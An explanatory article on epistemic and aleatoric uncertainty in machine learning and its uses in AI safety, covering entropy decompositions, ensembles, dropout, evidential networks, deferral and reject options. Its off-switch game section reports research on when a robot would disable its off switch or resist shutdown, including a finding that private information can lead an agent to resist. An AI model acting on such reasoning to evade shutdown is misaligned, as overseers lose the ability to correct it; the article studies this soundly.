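# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in arguments for AI safety

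## Missing knowledge and inherent noise

A forecaster can be unsure about an outcome because they lack knowledge or because the outcome is inherently noisy. Suppose a forecaster has a fair coin and a trick coin with the same face on both sides. They know which coin is which, but they haven't seen the trick coin's face and have no reason to favour heads over tails. They should give each coin a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. Looking at the trick coin would tell them how it will land, but the fair coin's chance of heads would stay at 50% even if they examined it or tossed it a thousand times first.

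The doubt about the trick coin is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from missing knowledge. The doubt about the fair coin is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from noise in the outcome and remains even for someone who fully knows the process that produces it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be exactly as unsure about the word as about the toss, but a dictionary removes only the doubt about the word.

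The distinction matters for AI safety because several proposals have a machine-learning system respond to uncertainty by, for example, asking a human, holding back from an action, trying something out to learn from it, or raising an alarm about an unfamiliar input. These responses seem to call for epistemic uncertainty in particular. Two separate questions are whether each proposal needs the distinction and whether present-day neural networks can make it.

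### How one forecast hides two kinds of uncertainty

A Bayesian learner keeps a set of rival hypotheses and gives each a weight. The weights it holds after seeing the data are its *posterior*. For the trick coin there are two hypotheses, "two-headed" and "two-tailed", each with weight ½. The two-headed hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1 and the two-tailed hypothesis gives it 0. To make a forecast, the learner averages these probabilities by weight:

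P(heads) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The result is the *predictive distribution*, the probabilities a model assigns to the possible outcomes for one input after taking a weighted average over its hypotheses. The fair coin has a single hypothesis with weight 1, so the sum is 1 × ½ = ½.

Now suppose each coin lands heads once. A two-tailed coin cannot land heads, so the trick coin must be two-headed. The forecast probability of heads on its next toss rises to 1, while the forecast for the fair coin stays at ½.

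Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a continuous version of the same case. Their learner has no information about a coin's bias and treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally probable. The average of these biases is again ½, so the learner makes the same forecast as it would if it were certain the coin was fair. The average does not show whether the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or from the randomness of the toss.

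Measuring the forecast more carefully does not reveal whether its uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or inherent noise. *Total uncertainty* is the spread of the predictive distribution, whatever its source. The usual measure is *entropy*, which is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With two outcomes the maximum is one bit, and the forecasts for both coins reach it.

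Averaging discards the information needed to tell the coins apart. A *second-order distribution*, which is a distribution over possible predictive distributions, keeps that information and shows how unsure the model is about its own probabilities. It puts all its weight on a ½ probability of heads for the fair coin, and splits its weight equally between probabilities of 0 and 1 for the trick coin. The coins also differ in forecasts of more than one toss, since the chance of two heads in a row is ¼ with the fair coin and ½ with the trick coin. An observer can't see this difference if the system only forecasts single tosses.

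### Calibration

Safety researchers often ask for models whose stated probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often things happen. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that when a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. They want calibration so that the people monitoring a system can tell when to trust it and when to override it.

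Calibration is useful, but it does not show whether a forecaster's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or inherent noise. Imagine 1,000 fair coins in one bag and 1,000 trick coins in another, half of them two-headed and half two-tailed. A forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss of every coin. The fair coins produce about 500 heads and the trick coins produce exactly 500. The forecasts match the frequencies in both bags, so an auditor who sees only the forecasts and results has no grounds for saying that the forecaster lacked any knowledge about the coins.

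A second forecaster, who inspects each trick coin before tossing it, announces 0% or 100% and is right every time. This forecaster is also calibrated, because calibration only compares forecasts with frequencies and doesn't measure whether a better forecast was possible. A human monitor who sees a calibrated 50% therefore knows that the model will be wrong about half the time, which may be reason enough not to rely on it, but doesn't know whether a second opinion or another measurement would do any better.

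### History of the terms

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is much older than machine learning. In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), the philosopher Ian Hacking examined how "probability" came to mean both a degree of belief and a statistical frequency. He found both meanings in Leibniz, who defined probability in 1678 as a ratio among equally possible cases, where "possible" could apply either to things or to propositions. According to Shells and Pebbles' *On Hacking's Emergence of Probability* (2016), Hacking's first book, from 1965, had left him dissatisfied with how rarely people distinguished "aleatory" from "epistemological" probability. The adjectives come from the Latin *aleator*, a dice player, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

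Engineers and risk analysts later applied the terms to the models they built rather than to probability itself. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the proposal to divide total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts to this literature, particularly to papers by Hora (1996) and by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009). Machine-learning researchers adopted the vocabulary in the 2010s. A 2014 paper by Senge and colleagues applied it to medical decisions, and Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis at Cambridge brought it into deep learning.

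Kendall and Gal (2017) quantified aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* One of their networks estimated the distance to each point in a photograph. An extra output, trained along with the distance estimate, gave the expected noise at each point, which they used as the aleatoric estimate. For the epistemic estimate, they ran the network 50 times, each time with a different random part switched off, and measured how much the answers varied.

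Kendall and Gal trained the network on a quarter, half and all of the Make3D dataset. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance barely changed (0.51, 0.52, 0.49). When they tested the network trained on all of Make3D on indoor photographs from another dataset, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance stayed low, at 0.46. They concluded that more data reduces epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty, and that only epistemic uncertainty grows on inputs unlike the training data.

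Their second experiment supports that conclusion less well. A network labelled every pixel of a street scene, and they again switched to indoor photographs. The epistemic measure rose almost ninefold. The aleatoric measure rose much less, from 0.111 to 0.264, but the general claim was that it should not rise.

Two years later, the survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman set out the definitions for machine learning as a whole, and current usage is close to theirs. *Machine Learning* (2025), an overview that compares the habits of physicists and machine-learning researchers, reports that most of the literature ties aleatoric uncertainty to the randomness of a repeated experiment and epistemic uncertainty to a state of knowledge. It adds that in machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which a larger training set would reduce. This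 is much narrower than "missing knowledge" in the everyday sense, and researchers dispute whether more data always reduces epistemic uncertainty.

### Uses in AI safety

Sometimes the distinction makes no difference. If a system must bet on the next toss, a bet on the trick coin is worth as much as a bet on the fair one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant this point to the Bayesians who consider a single probability sufficient. They reply that a system can often refuse or delay a decision, or act to reduce its uncertainty, and that the source of the uncertainty matters then. The safety proposals concern systems that have these options.

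*Deferral* is handing a decision to a human or another system instead of making it. Gal (2016) suggests it for critical systems in *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, the opening chapter of his thesis. When an output is highly uncertain, the system could pass the input to a human, or a fast, simple model could pass it to a slower, more elaborate one. He points to the first fatal crash of an assisted-driving system, in which a vision component failed to distinguish the white side of a trailer from a bright sky. A component that could detect its own uncertainty might have alerted the driver to take over. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) focuses more on the limits on asking. Its imaginary office-cleaning robot should throw out candy wrappers but put aside a stray cellphone, and it can check with the owners only occasionally, so it has to ask the questions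 whose answers are most useful. The kind of uncertainty therefore matters. A robot that asks whenever its forecast is close to 50% will ask about both the trick coin and the fair coin, but only the question about the trick coin can be answered, by someone who has seen it.

Exploration means taking an action that does not currently look best in order to learn from it. Amodei and colleagues object that common methods either pick some actions at random or view untried ones optimistically, and so make no attempt to avoid danger. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Epistemic uncertainty indicates both where there is something to learn and which actions have consequences the agent does not yet understand. Aleatoric uncertainty is a poor substitute, since an agent drawn to whatever it cannot predict could toss the fair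 coin forever. Gal also discusses exploration, but lists it separately from AI safety, as a way to learn from fewer trials and to spare time and equipment. High epistemic uncertainty is therefore a reason to try an action in his account and a reason for caution in *Concrete Problems*. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards caution, calling for agents that allow for the chance that their goal is wrong and that leave things alone when nobody has made clear how much those things matter.

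Novelty detection looks for *out-of-distribution inputs*, which are of a kind that the training data contained rarely or not at all. Gal imagines a website that names the breed of a dog in a photograph, and a user who uploads a picture of a cat. The site may still return a breed, but it should warn that the picture is unlike anything it has trained on. Real systems often omit the warning. Amodei and colleagues report that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors that trigger a fail-safe policy and flag the case for a human, and they insist on a low rate of false alarms because too many cause alarm fatigue in operators. That requirement is the best argument for separating the two kinds of uncertainty here. A blurred photograph of a dog that could belong to either of two similar breeds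 is uncertain but familiar, and a detector that uses total uncertainty will flag it. The same detector may also miss the cat if the network is confident about a breed.

Of these three agendas, only Gal's uses the words "epistemic" and "aleatoric" for a model's uncertainty. Neither word appears in the main text of *Concrete Problems*, and *Unsolved Problems* uses "epistemics" only in a passage on the judgement of political leaders and command centres. The difference is partly one of substance as well as wording. Amodei and colleagues ask for a model that "knows when it is performing badly", and one approach they discuss is estimating a model's error on new, unlabelled data. A model predicting coin flips will often be wrong even if it knows the coins are fair, so an estimate of total uncertainty could meet that demand without separating the two kinds.

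It becomes necessary one step later, when they consider what the system should do after noticing the problem. Asking a human or running a low-stakes experiment helps only if there is something to find out. They also suggest that an agent in a noisy room move closer to the speaker, which is harder to classify because it reduces the noise. Gal avoids calling the two kinds of uncertainty "reducible" and "irreducible" because a more precise measurement can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too.

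## How a prediction's uncertainty is split into two numbers

A second-order distribution distinguishes the fair coin from the trick coin, but it is awkward to act on. A robot deciding whether to ask its owner a question needs a number it can compare with a threshold. The usual solution is to express the forecast's total uncertainty as the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part.

### The entropy decomposition

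For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the entropy of the forecast in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This gives 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.469 bits when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 0 when p is 1 or 0. With more than two outcomes, the formula has one term for each outcome.

Now take a learner with several weighted hypotheses, each of which makes its own forecast. If the learner averages the forecasts first and then computes the entropy, the result is the total uncertainty. If it computes the entropy of each forecast first and then averages, the result is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, once someone told the learner which hypothesis was true. That remainder is the aleatoric part. The difference between the two results is the uncertainty that being told would remove, which is the epistemic part:

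entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the forecasts + mutual information

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one unknown reduces the entropy of another. The two unknowns here are the true hypothesis and the outcome. Mutual information is never negative, because a mixture of different forecasts always has higher entropy than those forecasts have on average. It is zero only when every hypothesis with any weight makes the same forecast.

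Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived this split for neural networks and called its terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, had already used the epistemic term to choose which example a human should label next. They wanted the example whose label would most reduce the entropy of the posterior. Calculating this directly means updating the posterior for every possible label of every candidate, then measuring the entropy of a distribution over a very large number of parameters. But mutual information is symmetric, so learning the label reduces uncertainty about the parameters by as much, on average, as learning the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label.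 They could therefore use the entropies of the forecasts, which are easy to compute. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

Because of the symmetry, the epistemic number is also the information about the hypotheses that the learner expects to gain from seeing one outcome. The trick coin's first toss settles which of two equally likely hypotheses is true, so its epistemic uncertainty is one bit. Users sometimes want different information. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that uncertainty about a model's parameters can differ from uncertainty about its predictions, and that BALD ignores which inputs the model will have to handle. A label can tell the learner a lot about the parameters without much improving its predictions on those inputs.

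### Three ensembles with the same forecast

An *ensemble* is a set of models whose forecasts are averaged, usually with equal weights. The three ensembles below all give heads a 50% chance on average. The last column measures uncertainty by variance instead of entropy, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

| Members' forecasts of heads | Entropy in bits: total = aleatoric + epistemic | Variance: total = aleatoric + epistemic |
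|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 1 = 0.469 + 0.531 | 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16 |
| Half 1, half 0 | 1 = 0 + 1 | 0.25 = 0 + 0.25 |

The first ensemble corresponds to the fair coin and the last to the trick coin. The middle one corresponds to a coin with a heavy bias in an unknown direction. Each of its members' forecasts has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the average is also 0.469, and the remaining 0.531 bits of the 1 bit total are epistemic. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If the coin lands heads once, the weight on the "0.9" hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the entropy over the two hypotheses falls by 0.531 bits, from 1 to 0.469. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used BALD to pick galaxy images for people to classify, describes the condition for a high score as "confident disagreement" between possible models.

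The variance column follows from the law of total variance:

variance of the outcome = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

A coin with probability p of heads has variance p(1 − p). The members of the middle ensemble have means of 0.9 and 0.1, so each has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is the aleatoric part. Each mean is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance of the means is 0.4² = 0.16, which is the epistemic part.

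Variance is the natural measure of uncertainty when a network predicts a quantity. Suppose two networks estimate the distance to a wall at 10 and 14 metres, each with a noise variance of 1. The aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 5. Kendall and Gal separated uncertainty this way in their distance experiment. Depeweg and colleagues note that variances are inconvenient because they are in squared units, and suggest taking the square root of each term. However, the roots no longer add up. In this example the two parts become 1 and 2 metres, while the total is about 2.24 metres.

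The two measures agree about the extreme ensembles but not about the one in between. Missing knowledge accounts for 53% of the middle ensemble's uncertainty when measured by entropy, and 64% when measured by variance. A rule such as "ask a human if more than 60% of the uncertainty is epistemic" would therefore require asking a human under variance but not under entropy. Manchingal (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that different families of methods are hard to compare because they report different measures, such as mutual information for Bayesian models and variance for ensembles.

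Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy split on artificial problems with known noise. In one, a network learned a wavy curve from 750 points clustered in three places, with noise that varied along the curve. The epistemic estimate was high in the gaps between clusters, where a new point would be most informative, but the total uncertainty did not pick out these gaps. The researchers then used either the epistemic part or the total to select new training data over 150 rounds. On this problem, the epistemic part led to a better final fit, with a test log-likelihood of −1.79 against −1.92 (higher is better). The gain was larger on a second problem, 1.18 against 0.57. On a third, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places, there was almost no difference.

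Even for these small networks on toy problems, the split depended on how the researchers approximated the posterior. One setting of their approximation closely matched a much slower reference method, but others did not.

### Why one softmax output is not enough

A network that sorts inputs into classes usually ends in a *softmax* layer, which turns one raw score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, the output amounts to a single number. That number would be 0.5 for all three ensembles in the table, so, like the averaged coin forecasts, it doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. The entropy decomposition doesn't help either, because a single network is an ensemble with only one member. The entropy of the average then equals the average entropy, so the epistemic part is zero for all inputs, even very unusual ones.

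Ordinary training data often lack the information too. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that predicts from X-rays whether a bone needs a cast, and gives a 50% forecast for a large group of scans that it cannot tell apart. If each scan has only one label, the labels split evenly whether every scan is ambiguous or half clearly call for a cast and half clearly do not, as with the two bags of coins. A second, independent label for each scan would distinguish the two cases, because two doctors would agree only half the time on the ambiguous scans but always on the clear ones.

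Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this observation into a training method. Their model learns to predict two independent answers to the same question, and it sees the first answer before it predicts the second. If the model already knows the true probabilities, the first answer tells it nothing new. If seeing the answer changes the forecast, the model was missing something. For an answer with probability p, they estimate the epistemic variance as:

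p × (probability of the same answer after seeing it once − p)

For the fair coin, the formula gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the coin heavily biased in an unknown direction, seeing heads once raises the chance of heads to 0.82, so the formula gives 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, the same figure as in the table. For the trick coin, it gives 0.25.

The method replaces disagreement between hypotheses with a slightly different quantity, which is how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that the model treats alike. Its main drawback is that it needs a second answer for the same input. A second doctor can read the same X-ray, but a health outcome happens only once per patient, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge.

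### Deep ensembles

In principle, a Bayesian neural network provides the second-order distribution directly. It has a posterior distribution over all possible settings of its weights, and each setting produces its own forecast. Calculating this posterior is infeasible for all but the simplest networks, so practical methods approximate it or use a substitute. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of these methods, stresses that producing a set of forecasts and measuring its uncertainty are separate steps. Either decomposition works with any method that produces a set of forecasts.

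The most direct way to get such a set is to train several networks. In *deep ensembles*, a method Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, an engineer trains the same architecture several times on the same data, starting from different random weights. Each network makes its own forecast for a new input, and the entropy decomposition applies as in the table. The epistemic part here measures *ensemble disagreement*, meaning how far separately trained models differ on one input.

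The method assumes that the differences between the trained networks reflect what the training data leave open. There is some reason to expect this, because a large network can fit its training data in many ways. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Fort and colleagues showing that training from different starting points leads to distinct solutions, with regions of poor performance between them. Networks with different solutions can agree on the training data and still disagree about an unfamiliar input. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that they will disagree whenever the data leave the answer open, and they may all make the same mistake.

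The memory and the compute needed for training and prediction grow in proportion to the number of networks. Five is a common choice, with diminishing returns beyond that, but it is a small sample of the possible hypotheses. Five completely confident networks cannot reproduce even the trick coin exactly, because the closest they can come to an even split is three against two. Their average forecast is then 0.6 or 0.4, and the epistemic part is 0.971 bits instead of 1.

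Several kinds of ensemble use less compute by sharing weights between members or saving copies of one network at different points in a single training run, but they tend to lose the diversity that makes an ensemble useful. BatchEnsemble, for example, gives each member only a small adjustment to a common set of weights. According to the survey, Zamyatin and colleagues found in a 2026 study that its members behaved almost identically.

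### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout* is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step to discourage them from relying too heavily on one another. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and treating repeated runs on the same input as if they came from different members of an ensemble. Kendall and Gal's 50 runs per photograph are an example.

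Training takes no more computation than for an ordinary network with dropout, but every prediction requires many passes. The method assumes that the randomly thinned networks approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior. This is a strong assumption, since the networks share almost all their weights and are variations on one solution. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. The estimate also depends on the dropout rate, which an engineer may have chosen to improve accuracy. A higher rate generally makes the forecasts vary more, regardless of what the network has learned. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* notes that researchers often calculate BALD scores from dropout even though the network's updates are not Bayesian. The score is then no longer guaranteed to measure expected information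 gain.

### Evidential networks

An *evidential network* directly predicts the second-order distribution in a single pass. It outputs a positive number for each class instead of a probability, and these numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. The relative sizes of the numbers determine the average forecast, and their sum determines how tightly the distribution clusters around that average.

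With two classes, the outputs (1, 1) and (100, 100) both produce an average forecast of 0.5. The first treats every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely, just like Hüllermeier and Waegeman's learner with no information about a coin's bias. Its one bit of total uncertainty divides into 0.721 aleatoric and 0.279 epistemic. The second puts nearly all its weight close to 0.5, and its one bit divides into about 0.996 aleatoric and 0.004 epistemic. Even the learner that knows nothing about the coin has mostly aleatoric uncertainty, because most of the biases it considers possible would still leave the next toss quite unpredictable.

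*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) notes that both parts of a Dirichlet distribution's entropy have exact formulas, so an evidential network needs no sampling. It takes about as much compute to train and run as an ordinary classifier. The difficulty is training it to output the right sum of Dirichlet parameters. In the X-ray example, a tight cluster around 50% and an even split between 0% and 100% may fit single labels equally well, so the sum has to depend partly on something other than those labels.

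The versions of the method differ mainly in how the network learns how concentrated its distribution should be. Sensoy and colleagues (2018) interpreted the network's outputs as amounts of evidence and added a penalty to the training objective that controls the concentration. The result is sensitive to the choice of penalty. *Prior networks*, which Malinin and Gales introduced in the same year, also train on examples from outside the normal data, for which the network should give a spread-out distribution. This approach relies on those examples resembling the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet in use. *Posterior networks*, from 2020, do not rely on this. They estimate how common inputs like the current one were in training and assign less evidence to rare ones.

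### Distance and density in feature space

The last family of methods measures how unfamiliar an input is instead of using second-order distributions. The softmax output may be too small to hold this information, but the network's inner layers hold more. They turn each input into a long list of numbers called *features*, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Images that the network treats as similar lie close together in this space.

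The *Mahalanobis* method fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, using a trained network's features for its training images. The uncertainty score for a new image is its distance from these distributions, adjusted for how widely each one spreads in each direction. *Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification* (DUQ) builds a similar distance into training, using a central point for each class. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU) measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately. A low density of training examples around the new image indicates epistemic uncertainty, and high entropy in the softmax output indicates aleatoric uncertainty.

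All three need only one network and one pass per input, plus some extra work in training or in fitting the clouds. They assume that the network places unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones. An ordinary network may not do this, because it learns only the features that distinguish its classes. A network trained on dog breeds could place a cat in the middle of a breed. DUQ therefore penalises a network that is insensitive to changes in its input, and DDU constrains the layers so that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs.

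A second assumption is that a lack of nearby data means a lack of knowledge. One of Depeweg and colleagues' experiments is a counterexample. They trained a network on 7,500 random moves in a square where an agent that crossed one edge was sent to the opposite side, but an agent that reached the opposite edge bounced off. Data were scarcest in one corner, but the epistemic estimate was highest in another, beside the edge with the more complicated behaviour, because the network needed more data to learn that behaviour. A detector based only on data density would have picked the wrong corner.

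Distance and density scores also have no natural unit. A distance of 12 is not measured in bits, so it can't be added to the entropy of the softmax output to get a total uncertainty. These scores can rank inputs from familiar to strange, which may be enough to trigger an alarm, but they don't measure how much the system would gain from an answer.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The older methods remain the standard ones. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the benchmark for quality and Monte Carlo dropout as a widely used baseline that takes less compute. They rate the best single-pass methods close to ensembles at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Work on evidential networks continues, and a more flexible replacement for the Dirichlet distribution appeared in 2025. The entropy decomposition is still the default way to turn a set of forecasts into two numbers, and researchers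 keep applying it to new problems. In interactive image segmentation, for example, a person gives a model hints about the outline of an object, and *BALD-SAM* (2026) uses the BALD score to choose where the next hint should go.

Gillis and Trappenberg add that the decomposition has known weaknesses. Mutual information can stay low when the members' forecasts are all vague but differ from one another. One alternative averages the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far apart two forecasts are, over pairs of members. This gives about 1.27 bits for the middle ensemble in the table. It gives infinity for the trick coin, because each half of the ensemble assigns zero probability to an outcome to which the other half assigns a probability of one. A bounded version avoids this, but researchers have not yet compared it systematically with mutual information on the standard tests.

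Large language models are harder to fit into this scheme. Training five of them to obtain one uncertainty estimate is rarely affordable, and their outputs are sentences instead of labels from a fixed list. Johnson and colleagues give the example of asking a model about digit 5641 of π. The answer "That is 7" may have a low probability because the model doesn't know the digit, or because it could equally well have said that the digit is odd. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses the second cause. The system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy over the groups. This removes the variation in wording, but the samples all come from one model, so the result is again a form of total uncertainty. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, it is still an open question whether free-form text allows a principled split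 into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

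## Deferral: when asking a human helps

A system that has an estimate of its own uncertainty still needs a rule for acting on it. One option is deferral, and the usual argument for it has three premises:

1. The system is unsure which choice is best.
2. A human knows what the system lacks, or can find it out.
3. Asking costs less than the losses it prevents on average.

The system should therefore ask. The same reasoning supports having a chatbot ask what an ambiguous request means and having a cautious agent consult a human mentor. The first premise can be true whatever the source of the uncertainty, so it holds for both the fair coin and the trick coin. The case for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty rests on the other premises, which depend on what the human knows.

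### The value of information

The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Suppose a cleaning robot finds a box of old papers in a corridor. Let U be the value to the owner of throwing the box out, compared with leaving it there. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the papers being rubbish, in which case U = +1, and 0.4 to the owner needing them, in which case U = −1. Throwing the box out has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Leaving it is worth 0, so a robot that cannot ask should throw the box out.

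The owner knows whether she needs the papers. If the robot asks, there is a 60% chance she tells it to go ahead, which is worth 1, and a 40% chance she tells it to stop, which is worth 0. Asking raises the expected value from 0.2 to 0.6. The value of the information is therefore 0.4, and asking is worthwhile as long as the interruption lowers the expected value by less than that.

Now suppose the robot can buy the owner a raffle ticket with the same odds and payoffs, and the draw takes place after the purchase. The owner knows no more about the draw than the robot does. If the robot asks, she will tell it to buy the ticket because the expected value is positive. That value is still 0.2, so asking gains nothing.

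Total uncertainty about U is the same for the box and the raffle (entropy of 0.971 bits, variance of 0.96), so a robot that relies on it can't tell them apart.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this calculation to show when a robot has an incentive to let a human turn it off. A robot with a fixed goal generally has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot's goal is to maximise U, the value to the human of an action it is considering, but it is unsure what U is. It can bypass the human and act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

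A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value under the robot's beliefs. Without the human, the robot has to decide on the average alone, and gets E[U] or 0, whichever is larger. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

For the box, the incentive is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard theorem in decision theory that the expected value of information is never negative.

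The formula assumes that the human knows U when she decides. In the raffle she knows only the average of U, so the first term shrinks to max(E[U], 0) and the incentive is zero. The paper makes the related point that, in standard models of sequential decisions, an agent that cannot learn more about its reward will behave the same if it replaces the range of possible rewards with their average.

The incentive also disappears if the human's decision is unrelated to U. If the owner tossed a coin to decide whether the robot could dispose of the box, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the robot would do better to act alone.

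Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot has a stronger incentive to keep its off switch the more uncertain it is. This is true only of uncertainty that the human can resolve. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0, its incentive to wait is about 0.4 times the standard deviation. Suppose two robots are each unsure about the value of an outcome, with a total variance of 4. The first robot is unsure only about what the human wants, so its standard deviation is 2 and its incentive is about 0.8. For the second robot, chance events after the action account for 3 of the 4. The human can resolve only the remaining variance of 1, which has a standard deviation of 1, so the robot's incentive is about 0.4.

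### Humans who make mistakes

Real owners sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose the owner of the box is right with probability q, whether or not the papers are rubbish. Waiting is then worth 0.6q − 0.4(1 − q) = q − 0.4, which exceeds the 0.2 the robot gets by acting alone only if q is above 0.6. So the owner has to be right more often than the robot's own best guess, and if asking reduces the value of the outcome, she has to be better by at least that amount.

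Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the owner of the box is right 73% of the time, and the robot's incentive to wait falls from 0.4 to 0.13. With β = 3, she is right 58% of the time, and the robot should act without her. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the child is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

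Even a rational human may decide badly if she lacks information that the robot has. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues studied a version of the game with this asymmetry and found that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in work by Milli and colleagues, in which an agent that infers what an imperfect human wants can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions.

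A designer might try to compensate by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot also receives a noisy signal of the human's preferences. The average value to the human was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

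### Chow's rule

Many systems can also decline to answer without asking anyone. In 1970, C. Chow worked out when a classifier should do this if each error has a loss of 1 and each rejection has a fixed loss of c. It should reject an input when the most likely class has a probability below 1 − c, because its best guess would then be wrong with a probability above c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If c is 0.2, the classifier should answer when one class has a probability above 0.8 and reject otherwise. It does not need the exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

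Chow's rule uses only total uncertainty. With c = 0.2 it rejects both the fair coin and the trick coin, because the best guess about either has a 50% chance of being wrong. This is correct if rejection is equally bad in both cases. For example, a sorting machine that discards every item it can't grade loses the item whatever the reason for the uncertainty. No human has to know the answer, so the second premise of the argument for deferral isn't needed.

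Chow assumed that the classifier knows the true probabilities, which leaves only aleatoric uncertainty. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, consider a learner with limited data. If the learner incurs a loss for its errors and a fixed penalty for rejecting, the best rule still uses total uncertainty, now computed from the predictive distribution. They then replace the loss with *regret*, the amount by which the learner's loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true process. The learner should then reject when its expected regret, which depends only on epistemic uncertainty, is greater than the penalty for rejecting.

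The three coins from the ensemble examples show the difference. Each has a 50% forecast, but the predictor that knows the process would make different numbers of errors on them:

| Coin | Learner's expected error | Error of a predictor that knows the process | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Heavy bias (0.9 or 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Trick | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If rejection costs 0.2, Chow's rule rejects all three coins, while the regret rule accepts the fair coin and makes a guess.

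Expected regret is the average reduction in loss from learning the true hypothesis before answering, which makes it a form of value of information. Franc and Paplham show that it matches the standard measures of epistemic uncertainty. It equals the variance of the hypotheses' means when the loss is squared error, and mutual information when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The two measures gave different epistemic shares for the heavily biased coin because they correspond to different losses. Neither share is a good basis for deferral, since 80% of a tiny uncertainty may be too little to justify asking a human. The system needs to compare the expected reduction in loss with the burden of asking.

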